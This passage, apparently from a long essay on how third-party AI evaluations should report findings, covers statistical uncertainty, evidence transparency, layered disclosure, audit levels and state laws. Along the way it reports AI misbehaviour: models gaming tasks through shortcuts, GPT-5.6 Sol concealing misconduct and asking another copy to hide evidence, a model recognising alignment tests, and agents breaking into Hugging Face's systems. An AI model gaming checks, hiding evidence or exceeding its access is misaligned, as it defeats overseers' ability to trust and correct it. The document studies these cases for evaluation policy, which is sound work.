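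A bigger change came on 20 November, when METR published results on a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some would take people far longer than the old tasks, and some are more open-ended. The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

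The human times behind these figures have become less reliable, however. In the original study, METR relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of 169 tasks, or about 12 percent. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR lacked valid timings for 29 percent of tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Most human times in the November set are estimates. Timing several experts on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive, and *BRIDGE* (2026) argues that human studies can't keep pace with new tests. It proposes predicting human times from how well AI models do, which would be cheaper but would make the scale a less independent check on AI.

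METR also added tasks that call for judgement, where software can't check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR is best known for publishing a score, but it used grades for this task. METR's Matt Putz said that such tasks are hard to study and especially hard to quantify.

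This matters because much real work is of this kind. Faisal cites an estimate by the author Ramez Naam that OpenAI's models have an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes on tasks from the company's own staff. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives a figure 41 times as long. METR has never claimed that its horizons apply to office work in general, but a reader who sees only the number can't know that.

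### Cheating, budgets and harnesses

Even on tasks that software can check, a score depends on choices that readers can't see from the number alone. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose successes on METR's tasks would have given it a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of those successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the difference equals about four months of progress.

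METR's lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours and over 270, differ by the equivalent of more than a year of progress. The gap also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If METR had counted the cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have come first.

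Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, which is why that estimate was so uncertain. METR also thinks the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the result may come from the test's design. And a reader worried about hacking might see the extraction of hidden source code as evidence of skill.

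A model's score also depends on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it can use. In a UK AI Security Institute test on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. A score from such a test is only a lower bound on what the model could do for an attacker with more money, and it can't fairly be compared with a rival's score from a different budget.

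OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider the expected cost of a success. If a model breaks into a system on 5 percent of attempts and each attempt costs $20, an attacker will need 20 attempts on average and spend about $400, which is cheap for a serious crime. But this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the model always breaks into one system in 20 and never into the others, the average is still 5 percent, but retrying on a system it failed to break into doesn't help. GPT-5 consistently succeeded at some of METR's tasks and consistently failed at others, which suggests that evaluators should check whether repeated attempts improve a model's chances.

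A poor harness can also lower a score. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the information a model needs during a long run. An evaluator who left out compaction would have underestimated the model.

### Why 83 and 87 may not differ

A model's score also depends on which tasks the evaluator happened to choose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), uses the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks. The standard error is the square root of 0.83 × 0.17 / 100, or about 3.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a rough 95 percent interval of 76 to 90 percent. A better method, developed by the statistician Edwin Wilson, counts a true success rate p as compatible with the result if p is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100) of 0.83. This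 gives 74 to 89 percent, which is ISED's figure.

If a second model succeeds on 87 tasks, the same method gives 79 to 92 percent. The intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the models is real, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If the two models attempted separate samples of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the second model could be anywhere from 6 points worse to 14 points better. The 4-point gap between their scores would become convincing only with about 610 tasks for each model.

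If both models are given the same tasks, comparing them depends only on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the second model solved everything the first did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four tasks would be like a coin toss, and all four would go to the same model one time in eight. This result would therefore be weak evidence that the second model is better. If the second model instead solved 12 tasks that the first failed, but failed 8 that the first solved, it would still lead by four, but the evidence would be even weaker. Readers need the result for each task, not just the totals, to tell these cases apart.

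These intervals cover only luck in the choice of tasks. They don't allow for a poor harness, a small budget or undetected cheating, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

### What a score should carry with it

How an evaluator should set up a test depends on what it wants to claim. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Appropriate set-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do this task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Whether a model can break into a well-defended network |
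| Comparison: one model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | METR's time horizons |
| Safeguards: the protections hold | The strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount | The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5, in which experts built a custom harness to reuse a successful attack |

A single score cannot serve every purpose. Suppose model A scores 60 percent in a shared harness and model B scores 70 percent. With a harness built for each model, A reaches 85 percent and B reaches 75 percent. B is better under the shared conditions, but only A crosses a danger threshold of 80 percent. A regulator who relied on the comparable scores would worry about B instead of A.

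OpenAI is not neutral here, since evaluators test its models and it wants them to use Codex, its own coding tool, for at least a baseline. But testing models at full strength tends to make them look more dangerous, so OpenAI's advice to do so isn't obviously self-serving.

OpenAI's recommendations overlap a good deal with ISED's. Together they suggest that a published score should come with at least:

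- the claim it supports and the kind of tasks behind it;
- the exact model, settings, safeguards and harness;
- the budget, and whether performance was still rising at the limit;
- the number of tasks and a confidence interval;
- any cheating, refusals, contamination or broken tasks, and how much they affect the result;
- the evaluator's ties to the developer.

For the invented test, the evaluator could report 41 successes in 50, an interval of 69 to 90 percent, and a range of 74 to 86 percent under other reasonable ways of counting the shortcuts and crashes. These figures and a few lines on the model, harness and budget would fit in a paragraph and help an attacker very little. But readers would still have to trust the evaluator's judgment about which runs used shortcuts.

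### Why alignment findings resist a single scale

More successes on a capability test normally mean a more capable model, but it can be unclear whether a lower count of bad behaviour in an alignment evaluation is good news. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, because it suggested that the company would notice worse tendencies too. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

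Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, shows why a high score may not settle the question either. Apollo led the model to believe that doing well might block its release or cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered 100 percent of questions correctly on two versions of the test. But in 52 percent of the samples, and in none of the comparison cases, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. Reporting the score without the 52 percent figure would be misleading.

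Different kinds of bad behaviour are also hard to combine into one score. One model might take 30 small shortcuts in coding tasks, while another makes a single attempt to switch off its monitoring. Any overall score needs a weight for each kind, and people who disagree about the weights may rank the models differently. The worst behaviour may also be rare. If an evaluator sees no sabotage in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). A model that handles a million tasks a day could then commit up to 3,000 acts of sabotage daily. Even this limit holds only if the test runs resemble real use.

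Evaluators can still publish comparable rates for particular behaviours. METR's comparison of how often models cheat is a useful example, but it doesn't show which model is most likely to sabotage its developer. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how third parties should evaluate misalignment. It notes that a harness built for longer tasks may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to look for.

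## The case for publishing the full evidence

When a finding can't be expressed on a single scale, an evaluator can still publish as much of the evidence as possible and let readers weigh it. Cotra calls this evidence transparency. She argued for it in a personal essay in September 2026, when leaders of several AI companies were calling for slower development. People were debating how outsiders could verify that companies kept their commitments, and she thought this debate had skipped a step.

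### Evidence before verdicts

An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to check it. Cotra argues that neither exists yet for loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems undermine or escape human control. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to do this. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. It's hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. Cotra also finds companies' safety claims too vague to confirm or refute, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions.

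She therefore wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses and look for many kinds of evidence. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to accept the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. METR's treatment of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol is a small example, since anyone who disagrees with the standard way of counting can use one of the other two estimates.

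Cotra expects publishing the full evidence to help AI companies learn from each other. Researchers at these companies tell her that they read rivals' papers and risk reports for ideas about alignment training and monitoring, but that the documents rarely contain enough practical detail to be fully useful. Companies could in theory exchange evidence privately, but past attempts have been very difficult.

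Publication would also let scientists outside the companies take part in setting safety standards, which they struggle to do while they know so much less than the companies. A catastrophe would harm these scientists as much as anyone, but they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast. Cotra thinks standards written with their help would balance safety and speed differently.

Finally, publishing the evidence would let people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator announces only that the risk is acceptable, nobody can tell how good the investigation was, and a company can choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of the field. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator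 Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and Bak-Coleman argues that the standard can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. Publishing the evidence wouldn't remove these temptations, but it would make a softened verdict easier to spot. It offers less protection against an evaluator who leaves evidence out, because readers may not know that anything is missing.

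Some evaluators disagree that auditing is premature. Five days after Cotra's essay, Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Their main job is to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report publicly on the result. This may be more compatible with Cotra's approach than it looks, since trying to test a vague claim is a good way to show that it is vague. A bigger difference is that an evaluator who only checks claims might miss a danger that the developer never mentioned.

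### METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report

A verdict can leave out how well the evidence supports it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

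Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent, so even a unanimous result couldn't have shown that the chance was very low.

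The result wasn't unanimous at first, because five of the sixteen employees gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But only fifteen employees had put the chance below 50 percent. The sixteenth had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR worried that questioning only the employees with alarming answers could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, based on its own experiments with software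 developers, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

The reasoning also had gaps. AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed, without much argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

METR accepted the conclusion because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating research in any key field. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic if the original report had been its only evidence.

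A grade for the level of risk would have recorded only the agreement. Readers might have assumed that Anthropic had a sound way of judging its models and trusted it with the next one. But months of uneventful public use can't help anyone decide whether to release a new model. METR's verdict didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, because the claims in Anthropic's report applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

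Separate grades for the conclusion and the evidence would have been much better than a single grade. METR did include a table like this, which marked the main conclusion "Agree" but reported "Significant issue(s)" with the analysis. From those grades alone, however, Anthropic wouldn't have learned to offer an answer such as "less than 1 percent" in its next survey, as METR recommended, and other companies would have had no warning against repeating the mistake. The complaint wasn't routine, since METR found the evidence generally clear in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with another Anthropic report on the same model.

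The case shows why access matters as well as publication. Anthropic had disclosed that five employees first answered differently, but METR learned about the missing answer only from private correspondence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count in a revised report.

### How METR reported the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Cotra offers METR's report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as an example of evidence transparency. For the report, Cotra spent six days at OpenAI with a METR colleague and a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

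METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It lists the seven questions it agreed to investigate and several it did not, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning directly. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can tell an agent's words from METR's interpretation of them.

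METR also described the weaknesses of its own work. Three people couldn't read so many long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions, but these disclosures help sceptical readers check for bias.

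Putting these doubts in writing probably improved the investigation. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After METR raised questions about the data in early versions of its report, OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to 1,300.

The published report changed the public account of what had happened. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted METR's figure with the one or two agents previously thought to be involved. Because METR was open about its terms, critics could also challenge them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue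 AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered both the findings and what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

Cotra concedes that perfect transparency about evidence is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and must negotiate over companies' intellectual property. Cotra still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the incident "is about as good as mine". That seems too strong, because readers can judge the passages METR chose but can't search the other transcripts for passages that conflict with them.

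### The STREAM standard

Cotra's argument depends on how little scientists know about loss of control. But readers also often lack the information they need to interpret tests in chemistry and biology, where a simple verdict might seem more reasonable because there is more agreement about what would count as a dangerous capability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what developers and evaluators should report. Its first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and has 28 criteria in six groups.

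| Group | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger that the test bears on, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how well the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model, the active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out its abilities |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and the number of runs |
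| Baseline | How human experts performed, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and any notable disagreements about it |

Each criterion is worth one point, with half a point for partial compliance. A developer can withhold a dangerous or commercially sensitive detail without losing points if it shares that detail with an independent body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and that body comments on it publicly. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the extra work, and found that many criteria take only a few sentences to satisfy.

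*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared the STREAM standard with developers' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers had published these reports that spring, before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met by any. None of the reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

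Combining the best parts of the three reports makes them look better than they were individually. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Much of the missing information would have been easy to supply. All three companies used versions of the same virology test, for example, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only the other two gave scores for human experts.

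Such omissions can change what readers conclude. On OpenAI's version of the virology test, in which the model chose one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method. But a reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

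Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts took the harder version of the test. The original report showed that Gemini was improving but gave little idea of how much it might help a would-be attacker.

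The study covered only three reports from a single season, and its authors had helped to write the standard. They also chose companies that already published a lot, so the rest of the industry was probably worse. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. More recently, SecureBio reported a virology score of 52.0 percent, plus or minus 0.3, for an OpenAI model after at least ten runs, and compared the model with human experts. The margin is so narrow that it presumably covers only variation between runs, not luck in the choice of questions.

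### Cost, delay and misunderstanding

Full reports can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, on top of the researchers' time. Getting permission to publish also takes time. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes a METR report on loss-of-control risk at several companies that took months to produce. She complains that evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to make public. Publishing only grades would avoid most of these negotiations, but much of the money and time goes into finding out what happened, which an evaluator must do before it can give an honest grade.

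Delay may be a more serious problem. METR began reviewing Anthropic's February report on 6 March and sent Anthropic its two final versions on 27 April, 52 days later. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by almost 40 percent in that time. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered events only up to the middle of July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), wrote that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. An evaluator could announce its verdict at once and publish the evidence later, but news coverage might then follow the verdict, and few people might come back for the evidence.

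Most people also lack the expertise or time to assess a technical report, but one knowledgeable critic can find a mistake and tell everyone else, as METR did with Anthropic's survey. SecureBio serves both experts and ordinary readers by publishing a short summary with a link to the full report. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90 percent, and leaves the detailed methods to the full report. This works only if some expert reads the full version. Even then, McCaslin and colleagues note, experts may be unable to repeat a test that used a private model or private questions. Whether decision-makers use the extra detail is a separate empirical question.

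Selective quotation is harder to prevent. Anthropic could truthfully quote METR as agreeing that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, and a critic could quote METR, also truthfully, as finding the evidence inadequate. SecureBio publishes its own reports alongside developers' reports so that nobody takes its findings out of context. A determined company or journalist can still quote selectively, but other people can look up the full passage. If an evaluator publishes only a grade, it has already selected what readers see, and they can't check that selection against the evidence.

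A long report can also look more rigorous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests and conclusions are badly flawed, so nobody should use the standard to decide whether a model is safe. A large number of transcripts can create the same false confidence, especially when AI agents read most of them.

Anthropic's survey, on the other hand, looked less convincing once it came out that "none of the participants" referred to 16 people, that the lowest answer went up to 50 percent, and that one person hadn't answered. Length is therefore a poor guide to whether a report deserves trust. A better sign is a clear statement, written before the test, of what result would have led to a different conclusion.

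## The case for giving different readers different detail

An evaluator who publishes only a grade, a score or a full report gives everyone the same information, so a regulator learns no more than an attacker does. Under layered disclosure, the evaluator writes several reports on the same evaluation, each for a different kind of reader.

Giving different readers different detail fits well with Blackwell's theorem, under which extra detail can't hurt a single rational reader. When a passage in a report does harm, it usually does so through particular readers, such as attackers or rival developers. An evaluator who can withhold the passage from only those readers loses less useful information than one who deletes it for everyone. The approach depends on how well evaluators can sort their readers and on whether the people who see the detail do anything useful with it.

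### Three audiences

ISED wrote its guidance as part of a series by an international network of government evaluation bodies. Its default is to maximize transparency, with deliberate exceptions for material that could do damage. It distinguishes three audiences, and for the invented test of practice break-ins they might receive the following:

| Audience | What it should receive | In the invented test |
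|---|---|---|
| Public | Enough to understand and assess the result, without help for attackers | The 41 successes in 50, the interval, the counting rules and a general description of the systems |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent overseers | More sensitive material, under controls | The tasks, the transcripts and the prompts that raised the success rate |
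| Developer | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities it needs to fix | The transcripts that show how the model got past its safeguards |

A trusted body such as a government institute might see test tasks that the developer never does. ISED wants evaluators to hold back a large part of their test sets, because companies could train on them, and it thinks impartial third parties are well placed to keep the hidden part.

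When an evaluator can't publish its questions, ISED suggests explaining how it created and checked them, perhaps with made-up examples. ISED also asks evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from the published material, since even a harmless-looking description of a test might reveal the technique behind it. But the guidance doesn't specify who settles disputes over what to withhold, or what should happen if a developer ignores a list of vulnerabilities it received privately.

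Some information could reach the public only as an industry total. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments collect confidential figures, such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems subvert oversight, potentially as industry-wide aggregates. The public would see the trend without learning which company was responsible. Totals protect companies less when few report. If only three report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two.

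### AI Assurance Levels

Someone who reads only a summary needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels describe how much an audit can establish. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, because an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor still takes on trust |
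|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months testing one system, with a little private information | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of testing, document review and interviews, including repeats of some of the company's own tests | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
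| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception, including unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they regarded AAL-1 as the best existing practice and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They didn't think the higher levels were feasible yet.

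An auditor at AAL-1 might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding could rest on three weeks of testing through an ordinary programming interface, which might easily miss an ability that takes skill to draw out. The same finding at AAL-3 would be much more reassuring, but a bare grade of "low risk" would look identical in both cases. An assurance level mainly reflects access and effort, however, so it may not reveal poor methods, such as an auditor with months of access relying on a badly worded survey.

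The auditor could prepare a full audit report for directors, executives and sometimes regulators, and a lightly redacted version for other employees and relevant government bodies. Arbitrators would settle disputes over redactions. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could write a summary itself if the auditor attested that it was fair. METR gave readers a similar assurance about OpenAI's redactions to its report on the Hugging Face incident.

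Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. A certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covered, and the auditor would downgrade it after a material change. This would keep the public from relying on a favourable summary of a system the company had since replaced.

The public would probably learn much less under this proposal than under ISED's. ISED starts from openness and makes exceptions, whereas Brundage and colleagues argue that many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. "Layered disclosure" can mean a nearly complete report with a few cuts or little more than a grade, so people who agree on the principle may still disagree about almost everything the public version should include.

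### What the law requires

Several laws already specify which information goes to the public and which goes to the authorities, although they mostly apply to developers, not evaluators. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a company gives the EU's AI Office a report on each of its riskiest models by the time of release. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. It includes any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. A company that used no external evaluator has to justify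 that choice. The public receives a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the company may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards from that summary.

The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, wording that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues criticize as too vague in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). But the AI Office is a reader with enforcement powers. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission could demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

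California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue releases such a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, along with their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from public records requests.

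Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Without that description, readers might be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a training method or a bad result.

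However, the rule doesn't require a company to flag findings that it left out of its summary. The law also doesn't require the company to name its outside evaluators, publish their reports or let them check the summary. The main protection is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these provisions almost word for word. But a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal risk summaries. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports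 that developers can already register and that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November.

Illinois went further in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this requirement does not start until 2028. A fact sheet from the software reseller Carahsoft says developers must publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days, and send both to the state. The auditor will check whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still get a favorable audit.

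### Public opinions and private working papers

Financial auditing has given different readers different amounts of detail for decades. Investors see the auditor's opinion, usually a short standard statement that the accounts are fairly presented, though regulators now also require some discussion of difficult matters. The working papers, which record the auditor's tests and evidence, stay private. US standards require enough detail in them for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the work and the conclusions.

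Good records protect investors only if someone independent can read them. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, gave the company clean opinions for years before it collapsed in 2001, and Andersen employees destroyed audit documents as investigators began looking into Enron. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

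The act also limits what the public learns about the auditors. The PCAOB publishes the failings it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients. But under section 104, its criticisms of a firm's quality control become public only if the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

The PCAOB's 12-month rule gives a firm a strong reason to act. Suppose a repair costs $10 million and bad publicity would cost $30 million. If the PCAOB published its criticism immediately, the firm would lose the $30 million either way, and might not bother with the repair unless clients were likely to notice it. Under the 12-month rule, the firm can avoid the $30 million loss by spending $10 million on the repair.

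The drawback is that investors can go years without knowing about the problem. The PCAOB sent Deloitte a report with private criticisms in May 2008, and published them in October 2011 after deciding that the firm hadn't done enough to address them, despite the threat of publicity.

An AI evaluator could use the same rule, but 12 months would be far too long. At the recent doubling rate, models' time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a vulnerability before publishing it, but time horizons would grow by almost 80 percent even in those 90 days. The rule also suits some findings better than others. Anthropic could have corrected its employee survey within weeks, and a short delay in telling the public would have done little harm. But if a model already on sale can help someone attack a hospital, the hospital needs a warning immediately.

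A private evaluator would also struggle to make the threat credible. The PCAOB has legal authority over audit firms, whereas METR usually needs an invitation from the developer. A developer that can veto publication or decline to invite the evaluator back has less to fear from missing the deadline.

### Trusting the private readers

It's hard to say who should count as trusted. ISED suggests parties with an established role in improving safety in the public interest, which clearly includes its own network but may or may not include an outside scientist with a good record. Cotra wants such scientists to weigh the evidence for themselves, and a system that admitted only governments and accredited auditors would exclude many of them. Foreign governments are an even harder case. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI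 safety, but the two governments would first have to accept the same auditors.

Every additional reader also increases the chance of a leak. If each reader independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent with ten readers and 63 percent with a hundred. Evaluators who visit several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely but recommend precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and giving each evaluator access only to what the job requires.

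A leak can defeat the purpose of an inspection, as it did in financial auditing. KPMG hired former employees of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, which let KPMG improve the paperwork beforehand. KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer that learned which transcripts or systems an evaluator intended to sample could similarly improve them before the evaluator saw them.

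The case is also a warning about capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. People who understand frontier AI well enough to inspect it have often worked for a developer or would like to. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, with many board members from outside both industries. They would also like several governments to share the power to appoint its board. These measures could help, but a small group with sole access to the evidence is easier to influence than a large public. Enlarging the group to prevent capture makes leaks more likely.

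Even honest and discreet readers may do nothing. California's and New York's laws both require officials to review incident reports, but neither requires them to act on a worrying summary of internal risk. New York's law requires them only to consider passing such summaries to the attorney general. An agency could receive an alarming summary and take no action, and the public would have no way of knowing. The best evidence against this concern is that developers have fixed problems that government institutes found before release. But companies probably find it easier to act on a list of specific vulnerabilities than on a general warning that would require them to delay a product.

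### What the public can infer from a summary

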